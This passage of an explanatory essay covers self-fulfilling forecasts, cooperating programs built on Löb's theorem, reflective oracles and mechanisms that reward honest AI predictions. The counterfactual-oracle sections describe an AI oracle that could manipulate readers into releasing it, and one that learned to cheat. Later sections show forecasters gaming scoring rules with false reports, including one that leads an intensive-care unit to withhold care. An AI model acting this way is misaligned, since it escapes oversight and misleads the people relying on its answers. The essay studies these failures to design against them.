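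On Carr's account, the student's earlier opinions can select the fixed point, much as the first forecast does in retraining. If she gave success a probability of 0.5 on the supposition that her chance would match her credence, then learning that it will match should leave her at 0.5. This follows from conditionalization, the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. A more confident student could have equally good evidence that she is the kind of person who ends up at 0.9.

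Self-consistency alone doesn't satisfy Carr either. Suppose that any credence other than 0.79 makes the chance differ from it by 0.5, while a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79. Only 0.79 matches the chance it produces, but Carr denies that the evidence supports a 79 per cent chance of success. Konek and Levinstein's test allows only 0.79. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply at different times. Before the student forms a belief, she has no evidence that her handstand is 79 per cent likely to succeed, but she gains that evidence once she has a credence of 0.79 and knows it.

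Carr admits that giving up the pursuit of accuracy leaves a gap in the case for coherence and conditionalization. Joyce and others defended these rules as ways of getting close to the truth, and that defence fails if a person can know that breaking them would bring her closer. Konek and Levinstein try to close the gap by saying that a belief should become accurate in the right way. They compare this to buying a partner a birthday present. One could buy socks and slip the partner a pill that makes the partner want socks, but a good present suits the desires the partner already has. The comparison fits Emily well, since she would have to ignore a fact that existed before she formed any belief. It helps less with Bob, because his chance of success has no value he could discover first and then match.

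### Letting practical reasons decide

If the evidence allows Bob any credence, he can let his wish to live decide which one he adopts without going against the evidence. The usual objection to wishful thinking, that wishing doesn't make a belief true, doesn't apply to him, because being confident of success would make him succeed. He may still find it hard to become certain when his only reason is that certainty would save him.

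Practical reasons can favor false beliefs when they are used for more than breaking ties. In another of Greaves's cases, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it. Only 0.5 is self-consistent, and in this case it is also the most accurate credence she can adopt. But it would be best for her career to be certain that she will be passed over. She would then get the promotion, and her belief would be completely wrong. If practical reasons could be used only to choose among self-consistent beliefs, Bob could still be certain of success, but Alice would have to keep her credence at 0.5.

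### Whether a selected forecast is honest

A newspaper that announces a run risk of 0.9 passes Konek and Levinstein's test, since once depositors have read that forecast, no other would fit the situation better. The forecast also meets Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of honesty, which is self-consistency. But readers who call a forecast honest usually also assume that the forecaster found the risk to be high and then reported it. Before publication, the newspaper's evidence showed only that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if printed. If the newspaper prints 0.9 and attributes it to the bank's bad loans, the figure is right, but the explanation omits the newspaper's own choice of which figure to print.

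Suppose Anscombe's shopper could read the detective's record and bought whatever it listed. The record would contain no mistakes, and the detective could sincerely promise to correct any that appeared, but she would also be deciding what he bought. The newspaper is in a similar position. It could tell readers that 0.1 would have been equally correct, but this might change how they react, so it would have to work out the response function again for the longer message.

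Velleman's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling predictions is easiest to accept when someone is deciding something that affects only her, such as what to have for lunch. The newspaper's forecast affects other people's savings, so the newspaper isn't entitled to pick whichever forecast suits it just because either would come true.

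## Programs that predict each other

The newspaper has to predict its readers, but they can read what it prints. When two agents act simultaneously and each bases its choice on a prediction of the other, neither prediction comes first. Computer programs are the clearest example, because one program can receive another's source code and examine it before acting.

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives it these payoffs:

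| One program's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting gives a program a payoff 1 higher whatever the other program does, so two programs that take each other's action as given both defect and get 1 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, each able to read the others' code, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against such a program, an exact copy earns 3 and any other program earns at most 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this equilibrium highly fragile, because even an extra comment in one program's code makes both defect.

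A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does rather than to how it is written. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it predicts that the other will. If both predict cooperation, both cooperate, and if both predict defection, both defect, so the predictions are correct either way. The rule doesn't favour either outcome, just as a public that copies every forecast exactly doesn't favour any forecast.

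Two programs might each try to predict the other by running its code. Each run would then start another, and the chain would never end. The programmers could stop it at the thousandth copy and have that copy return a default action. Every earlier copy would return the same action, so the default, which looks like a technical detail, would determine whether the programs cooperate.

### How a search for proofs ends in cooperation

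In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. □P means "P has a proof from these axioms".

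FairBot's behaviour depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.

The arrow means "if … then", so □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove this only for statements P that it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every P. It therefore cannot prove □P → P for a false statement such as 0 = 1 unless its axioms contradict each other.

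The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose L has a proof. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that L has one, and from this and L it proves P. Hence if L has a proof, so does P, and arithmetic can prove this too. If arithmetic also proves "if P has a proof, then P", it can conclude "if L has a proof, then P". This is equivalent to L, so L has a proof, and therefore so does P.

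Take two differently written versions of the program, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. This follows directly from its code, so arithmetic proves □A → B.
2. For the same reason, arithmetic proves □B → A.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. With the first two steps, arithmetic therefore proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
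4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program ever runs the other. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving the result. The last step follows because each program cooperates as soon as it finds the proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reaches it by assuming that the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, but the step doesn't need that assumption. Soundness does guarantee that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

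### Why provability leaves only one answer

When the programs use ordinary predictions, their rules combine into "A if and only if A", where A means that they cooperate. This is true whether or not they cooperate. If they use proofs instead, the rules combine into "A if and only if □A", where □A means that A is provable. By a theorem of provability logic that Barasz and colleagues use, such an equation has exactly one solution if A appears on the right-hand side only inside a □.

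The reason is easier to see when the programs' behaviour is worked out in levels. At each level, □P counts as true if P was true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □P counts as true there. The programs' real behaviour is the behaviour that stays the same from some level onward. Each level depends only on lower ones, so the calculation is not circular and has only one possible result.

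The uniqueness theorem does not inherently favour cooperation. A mirror-image program could search for a proof that the other program will defect, defect if it finds one, and cooperate otherwise. The table applies the same method to the three possible pairs.

| First program seeks a proof of | Second program seeks a proof of | Level 0 | Level 1 | All higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Cooperation | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
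| Defection | Defection | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| Cooperation | Defection | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Only the second cooperates |

In all three pairs, each program is written to match the other's action, so ordinary self-consistency would allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the third pair, both proof searches fail, so FairBot defects by default and earns 4, while its mirror image cooperates by default and earns 0. The programmer therefore determines the outcome by choosing which action requires a proof.

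The outcome also depends on how long the programs search. A real program has to stop searching at some point, perhaps after checking every proof of up to a million characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources, and two FairBots with a high enough limit still cooperate. If the limit is too low to include a suitable proof, both searches fail and both programs defect.

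One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof may use the additional axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, because it could not rule out a proof of the false statement that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

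### Grounding the loop in a small chance of cooperation

Finding proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 avoids this problem by using simulation instead and ensuring that the chain of simulations ends. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

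When two of these programs meet, every copy in the chain has a chance ε of being the last. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last one cooperates and all the others repeat its action, so both players' programs cooperate with certainty. If p is the probability that each cooperates, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)p,

and the only solution is p = 1. Without the grounding, the equation would be p = p, which every probability satisfies.

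The default action determines the outcome, even if the programs use it only one time in a thousand. The value of ε affects only the running time. If the programs defected with probability ε instead, the equation would be p = (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is p = 0, so they would always defect.

Players also have a reason to cooperate with the grounded program. With the payoffs above, a player whose program cooperates with probability q earns

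1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε)

on average. This rises with q as long as ε is below ⅔. When ε is 0.05, constant cooperation earns 3 and constant defection earns 1.15. The player's program can't cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same input there as in the real game.

Oesterheld later showed that the grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the grounded program cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program does too, whether or not it runs the simulation. Therefore, if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, it cooperates. This conditional can be proved in arithmetic from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates. FairBot finds that proof, and both programs cooperate.

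### Which outcomes the programs can sustain

These methods determine what a given pair of programs will do, but the players still have to choose which programs to submit. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach through independent choices, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1. Both players earn 3 in one equilibrium, and both submit constant defectors and earn 1 in another. In a third, one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates half the time, so the first player earns 1.5 and the second earns 3.5. FairBot's programmer chose in advance which outcome it would try to prove. Barasz and colleagues leave open how such programs should agree on an outcome in games with several good ones.

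Tennenholtz's proof relied on programs that recognise exact copies. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how many of the same outcomes programs can sustain by simulating each other instead. The 2019 program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and if ε is below one half, new simulations start faster than the grounding ends them. In the newer design, a program first draws a number of past rounds at random, then simulates all the programs as if they were at earlier rounds of a repeated game. Each simulation has fewer rounds left to simulate, so the process ends.

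If the programs can all read the same sequence of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their choices, as long as everyone gets strictly more than the forced minimum. Without shared random numbers, they can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates dividing their plunder. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. The first pirate can defect and take 14 unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

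Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs each simulate it with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what the first program actually does. Both hire a lawyer in only nine of sixteen games, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium. With shared random numbers, both would detect the same defection and punish it together.

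Shared randomness is unnecessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. For other games, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared randomness cannot reproduce all of Tennenholtz's outcomes, and they leave open exactly which ones it can.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

FairBot needs to predict only one action of one program. An ideally rational agent would need probabilities for everything that other agents might do, including agents who are working out probabilities for what it will do. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the game has the same structure as Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If both players were deterministic programs that predicted each other perfectly, no pair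 of choices would be consistent, because the loser would always have chosen differently.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem with an oracle in the computability theory sense, an imaginary device that programs can consult, not an AI system. A program can give a reflective oracle any machine M and number p, and ask whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

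Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will return 1 with a probability greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

Random answers also ensure that a reflective oracle exists. The bank with the deposit guarantee had no correct forecast because its response curve jumped over the diagonal. An oracle's answer jumps in the same way, from no to yes, as the probability passes p. Letting the oracle give any random mixture of yes and no at exactly p fills the gap with a vertical line, which the diagonal has to cross. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for all questions at once with a version of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions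 that return a range of values at some points.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a machine that returns 1 with a probability above ½ exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, asks the oracle about this machine and acts on the answer. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then acts at random too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

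They don't apply their construction to the stag hunt, but this is easy to do with the payoffs from the earlier section. Each hunter asks the oracle whether stag is the better choice, and the oracle answers yes to each with the same probability.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Expected payoff from stag | Expected payoff from hare | What each hunter earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
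| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three oracles satisfy the definition. Whoever supplies the oracle therefore chooses the equilibrium, and neither the definition nor Kakutani's theorem gives any reason to prefer one oracle to another. A designer could add a tie-breaking rule, such as always taking the least fixed point, but that would be a further choice. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, so agents who use any reflective oracle in this way both defect, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

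### Learning agents that share an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce estimates that converge to each answer, although nobody can tell at any given point how close the estimate is.

A Bayesian player is sure to learn to predict her opponents if her initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to the strategies her opponents really use. This condition is hard to meet because the opponents' strategies depend on their beliefs about her, and a class of strategies often leaves out the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a reflective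 oracle to construct a class that contains these responses as well as every computable strategy. They prove that some limit-computable strategies lead players close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if the players don't know the rules at first. The oracle selects what they call a "commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have each agent predict its own actions along with everything else. The agent's predictor is a weighted mixture of programs, each describing a possible world that includes the agent, with more weight on simpler programs. Some of those worlds contain other agents that use the same predictor, so the programs must be able to query the mixture they belong to. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a self-consistent predictor of this kind exists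 for any suitable choice of weights, but note that it may not be the only one.

These agents treat their own choices as evidence about agents that resemble them. An agent facing an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore cooperate, as functional decision theory also recommends. But the same kind of reasoning can trap an agent. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any deterministic environment and any deterministic way of behaving in it, some initial beliefs make that behaviour look best. The agent expects disaster if it does anything else, so it never tries and never finds out that it is wrong. Its initial beliefs can then determine its behaviour permanently.

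All agents who use this predictor must share its oracle and its initial weights. With ordinary reflective oracles, agents can start with different beliefs but must still consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues compare their predictor to a neural network trained on records of interacting agents, which returns a prediction without working through an endless chain of simulations. If the comparison holds, the training data select the fixed point before the agents meet, and agents built on the same network share it, though agents from two different companies might not.

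### When the programs have different foundations

Two FairBots that use different axioms still cooperate if both sets of axioms can prove everything in some common system strong enough for Löb's argument. The two sets may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot's axioms include the consistency of arithmetic and the other's include its inconsistency.

The second FairBot's false axiom can hurt it against other opponents. One such opponent searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic is consistent, this program always defects. But the second FairBot can prove from its axioms that the search succeeds, so it cooperates and earns 0.

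Differences in caution can also prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBots that need increasingly strong assumptions before they cooperate. Any program of the same general type that defects against constant defectors will fail to cooperate with the more hesitant FairBots. PrudentBot can fail in a similar way against Oesterheld's grounded program. If ε is 0.05, the grounded program defects against a constant defector with probability 0.95. A PrudentBot that requires this probability to be at least 0.99 will therefore defect, and the grounded program will cooperate only 5 per cent of the time. Oesterheld shows that the two cooperate if PrudentBot's threshold is no higher than 1 − ε.

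Two grounded programs with opposite defaults do worse than two that both cooperate by default, which earn 3 each. With opposite defaults and an ε of 0.01 for both, each program cooperates in about half of all games. Their random numbers are independent, so both cooperate in only about a quarter of games, and each earns about 2. If the program that cooperates by default uses an ε of 0.001 instead, each cooperates in only about 9 per cent of games, and both cooperate in fewer than 1 per cent.

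Mismatched oracles can be worse still. Suppose one hunter consults an oracle that always answers "stag" and the other consults one that always answers "hare". The first earns 0 and the second earns 4, whereas each would earn 8 if both consulted the "stag" oracle, or 6 if both consulted the "hare" oracle. Each oracle correctly predicts the hunters who consult it, but here each hunter's partner consults the other oracle.

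If they hunt together repeatedly, the first hunter may learn what the second does. Always hunting hare is a computable strategy, and the class that Wyeth and colleagues construct contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle they build it from. Once the first hunter learned that the second always hunts hare, it would switch to hare and earn 6. But a more complicated strategy that depends on the other oracle's answers may lie outside the class, and then their theorems don't guarantee that the first hunter will ever learn to predict it.

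## Removing the influence of the answer

Several forecasts can be correct for the same bank only because depositors react to the one they read. If the forecast had no effect on them, only one probability would be correct. The newspaper can't stop depositors from reacting, but it can change the question it asks its AI system or how it rewards the answer.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

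Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed the counterfactual oracle for a very pessimistic case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Their remedy is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote. For the bank, an episode would go like this:

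1. The newspaper asks for the probability of a run.
2. The oracle stores its answer where nobody can read it yet.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good, which it does with a small probability such as 1 in 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero. Only then does the newspaper print the answer.
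5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see whether a run happens and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The answer can affect the reward only when nobody reads it, and in those cases it doesn't change the probability of a run. The usual argument for proper scoring rules then applies, so the best answer is the baseline.

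With a baseline of 0.4, the oracle reports 0.4. Reporting 1, the best answer for a system scored on its published forecasts, would earn a quadratic score of −0.20 in the hidden cases instead of 0.52. But once depositors read the 0.4, the probability of a run falls to 0.355, so the published forecast is 4.5 percentage points too high.

The oracle thus picks none of the bank's three fixed points, but its answer moves by only one percentage point when the baseline does. Any rule that always reports a single fixed point must jump somewhere as conditions at the bank change. The printed forecast still affects depositors, but the oracle has no incentive to favor any particular effect. In the toy problem where one of Armstrong's oracles learned to cheat, a version that learned only from hidden answers did not learn to cheat.

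Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned baseline profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of its baseline plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and its only self-consistent prediction was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when predictions were hidden, but not when people saw them. By the formula, the remaining error is 30 per cent of the baseline. The experiment shows that the network learned the baseline, but it doesn't test what happens when there are several self-consistent answers, because each company had only one.

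The design doesn't depend on rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a version that predicts the next observation on the assumption that an erasure has occurred. The same system could also predict without that assumption, and Armstrong suggests comparing the two predictions to see how much influence the answer has. In the bank example, the second prediction would have to be self-consistent, so the measured influence would depend on which answer the system settled on. It would be 0.3 if the system settled on 0.1 and 0.5 if it settled on 0.9. Counting how often runs follow a printed 0.4 would avoid this problem.

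### What the hidden cases cost

Operators will want few erasures, because each one withholds an answer that somebody wanted. But the oracle learns only from erasures. Estimating a baseline of 0.4 to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 370 of them. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, operators would have to ask the oracle about roughly 37,000 comparable banks.

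The hidden cases must also resemble the cases the reader cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still try the treatment when the answer is hidden, because otherwise there is no result to score. At the newspaper, readers who are used to a forecast every Monday might be alarmed by a blank space, and the oracle would then learn the probability of a run after a blank space.

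*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses to choose its answer. The newspaper could then print every forecast. But with no cases where the forecast was hidden, it couldn't check the model's predictions of what happens without one.

### When the answer leaks

The argument for the baseline fails if hidden answers reach depositors by another route. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would be strongly tempted to ask again anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they want to know the answer.

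A second company can cause the same leak without breaking any rule. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and each independently hides a random one in a hundred of its oracle's answers. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, depositors can still read the second's 99 per cent of the time. Rubi and Johannes point out that each oracle then predicts the effect of the other's forecast, and that the two can settle only on a fixed point.

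The table shows a new calculation of how much leakage the bank can tolerate. Leakage here means that in some share of the hidden cases, depositors see the same forecast anyway and react as usual. The table lists the forecasts that would then match the frequency of runs in the hidden cases.

| Share of hidden cases that leak | Forecasts that match the record |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.395 |
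| 50% | 0.348 |
| 90% | 0.155 |
| 99% | 0.105, 0.61 and 0.885 |

Small leaks do little harm here, though they shift the answer slightly and restore a weak incentive to steer. With a 10 per cent leak, a system maximising its quadratic score would announce about 0.38. Several answers return only when more than about 94 per cent of the hidden cases leak. Two independent oracles exceed that limit if they rarely hide their answers. But if each hid 10 per cent of its answers, the only answer would be 0.155, far from the baseline the design was meant to report. The newspapers could avoid the leak by hiding their answers on the same occasions, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

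Rubi and Johannes consider other hidden worlds. An oracle could predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world might build another oracle and ask it the same question. A world in which no oracle can exist avoids this problem, but it may be too unlike the real one to be useful, and nobody knows how to train a system to predict it. A third option replaces the oracle with a simpler one that always gives the same answer. If the replacement always printed 0.5, the bank's oracle would report 0.476, the probability of a run after that announcement. This answer is also unique, but it depends on someone's choice of 0.5.

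### Whether readers want to know about a world without the forecast

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking how likely an event is on the assumption that the asker never learns the answer. The asker knows this assumption is false, because she is about to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer gives the event's probability in a situation she will not be in.

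For the original bank, the objection amounts to an error of 4.5 percentage points, which many depositors would not notice. The objection matters far more at the bank with the deposit guarantee. There the counterfactual oracle reports a risk of 0.7, and the guarantee follows and cuts the risk to 0.1. Any depositor who withdraws because of the reported 0.7 has been misled about the risk she faces.

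The same figure is useful to the central bank, however, because the bank needs to know what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the related point that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent those risks. So the objection is strong when the reader wants to know what will happen, but weak when she is deciding whether to intervene.

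A newspaper might print both probabilities, as in "0.4 before you read this, 0.355 afterwards". But that is a different message, and depositors may react to the second number. If they treat it as the forecast, the newspaper has to correct it again, and repeated correction leads to 0.1. Heitzig still asks what will happen after the answer is read, but proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of picking one.

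### Forecasting the outcome for each reaction

A weather service can say how likely flooding is if the river reaches four metres without predicting whether it will. A newspaper could likewise give the chance of a bank run for each possible level of whatever its forecast changes. Suppose the forecast affects the bank only by changing how much money depositors withdraw on the first morning. If a run has a 5 per cent chance after light withdrawals and a 95 per cent chance after heavy ones, the newspaper can print both figures, and they will be correct however readers react.

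Boeken and colleagues state the condition that makes this work. Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome and A the intermediate variable. The condition is

P(Y | A, F announced) = P(Y | A) for every forecast F.

Once A is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through A, and A and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

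The harm from a hidden common cause is easy to miss. Suppose bad news about the bank's loans leads to heavy withdrawals and also makes the bank more likely to fail. Heavy withdrawals after a reassuring forecast are then a sign of bad news, but after an alarming forecast they may only be a reaction to the forecast. The condition fails because the chance of a run after heavy morning withdrawals depends on what the newspaper printed.

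If the condition holds, exactly one conditional forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If one knows only which variables influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only under this kind of separation. Without it, some response compatible with the same causal diagram leaves no correct forecast. The responses in their proof have jumps, so the theorem is consistent with the 1954 result that continuous responses always have a fixed point.

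In their example, policymakers facing an epidemic impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. No unconditional forecast then comes true. The pair of conditional forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains correct even after policymakers read it and impose distancing. Climate scientists already forecast this way when they give future temperatures for several levels of emissions.

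Conditioning removes the choice among fixed points only by leaving out a probability that depositors can make true, so readers learn less. A depositor who reads "5 per cent after a light morning, 95 per cent after a heavy one" still doesn't know which kind of morning to expect. If the newspaper adds a probability for that, it is again making an ordinary forecast that influences its own target. If readers react to the overall risk this forecast implies, the bank's three fixed points return, now as chances of a heavy morning of about 6, 61 and 94 per cent.

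### Why honest conditional forecasts still need a special reward

Even with the right intermediate variable, an ordinary scoring rule may reward a false report, as it did when a forecaster lied about the better of two actions. The forecast still changes how likely each condition is, so the forecaster scores better by bringing about the most predictable condition.

Boeken and colleagues also give a traffic example. A forecaster announces a terrible jam on a road where jams are hard to predict, which sends everyone to a more predictable road.

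The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers a worse case, in which the highest-scoring report is false even for the conditions that occur. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.5 in one condition and 0.9 in another, and the second condition arises only if the forecaster reports 0.8 for it instead of 0.9. An honest forecaster then ends up in the first condition with an expected quadratic score of 0.50, while one who falsely reports 0.8 ends up in the second with 0.80. Boeken and colleagues prove that every ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild technical assumption fails like this for some way the condition could respond to the forecast. This holds whether the forecast determines the condition or leaves every condition some chance.

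Few real populations would respond so perversely. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every possible response, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. The traffic example assumes only that drivers avoid jams, so it is a better guide to problems in practice.

One remedy applies when the forecast goes to a decision-maker who picks the action with the highest expected value. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus to the value of the result:

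reward = U + Δ × S,

where the value U and the score S both lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is less than the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions. Take their decision-maker whose two actions succeed 50 and 25 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. If S is 1 minus the squared error, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. The lie that made the second action look better now earns only about 0.41.

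The bonus must shrink when the actions are nearly equal. With a gap of one percentage point, Δ must be below 0.01, so the forecaster has little reason to be precise. The reward also doesn't depend on the exact figure for an action that nobody takes, so the forecaster could report any success rate below 50 per cent for the second action without reducing its reward.

The other remedy is the score that rewards accuracy alone. By itself, this score gave no basis for choosing among the bank's three fixed points. Using it with a conditional forecast that meets the separation condition leaves nothing to select, because only one value is correct in each condition that can occur. The newspaper must observe at least two comparable banks in each condition after the same forecast.

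Boeken and colleagues compare this with a method that Chen and co-authors proposed in 2011, which divides each score by the probability of the condition that occurred. If a condition arises once in twenty cases, the score is multiplied by twenty when it does. Every condition then counts equally on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by making one of them more common. But whoever pays the forecaster must know these probabilities, and none of them can be zero, so a decision-maker must sometimes take actions that look terrible.

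Separation also simplifies retraining. If every condition has some chance of occurring whatever the forecast, one round of retraining with enough data reaches the correct forecast, and later rounds leave it unchanged. At the original bank, by contrast, the answer depended on the starting point. Boeken and colleagues concede that the separation condition may be hard to justify in practice. Their proofs also require the intermediate variable to take separate values, such as "light" and "heavy", rather than a continuous range.

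### Setting predictors against each other

A rival forecaster can replace the extra observations. *Joint Scoring Rules* begins with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Retraining moves the predicted risk for these patients back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its score reports exactly 70 per cent, so the patients don't get the care and nine in ten die.

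Asking for both conditional risks isn't enough if only one forecaster answers. The forecaster can correctly report a 90 per cent risk without extra care but falsely report 95 per cent with it. The care then looks harmful, so the unit withholds it, and the forecaster gets a quadratic score of 0.82 for the 90 per cent prediction, compared with 0.68 if it had reported both risks honestly.

The proposed mechanism has two or more predictors, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the quadratic score, the first one's expected reward is

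2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two reports for the chosen action and q is the true probability. The deduction for uncertainty is the same for both predictors, so it cancels. Neither gains when the outcome becomes easier to predict.

The decision-maker must also choose in a way that lets an honest predictor expose a, dishonest one. In the main version, she judges each action by the most favourable report about it. Suppose both predictors claim that 95 per cent will die with extra care. Either can switch to the true 20 per cent, which leads the unit to give the care, and earn about 1.1 at the other's expense. If one predictor instead claims that nobody will die without extra care, the unit withholds it and an honest rival earns about 1.6. When both are honest, each earns zero, and neither can do better by changing its report.

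*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that the reports about this action are honest. It also proves a uniqueness theorem: no other kind of symmetric score can achieve this for every set of preferences. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't need to say which are good. The theorem doesn't apply to the reward that includes U, because that reward isn't symmetric. The paper concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody has to build the competition deliberately.

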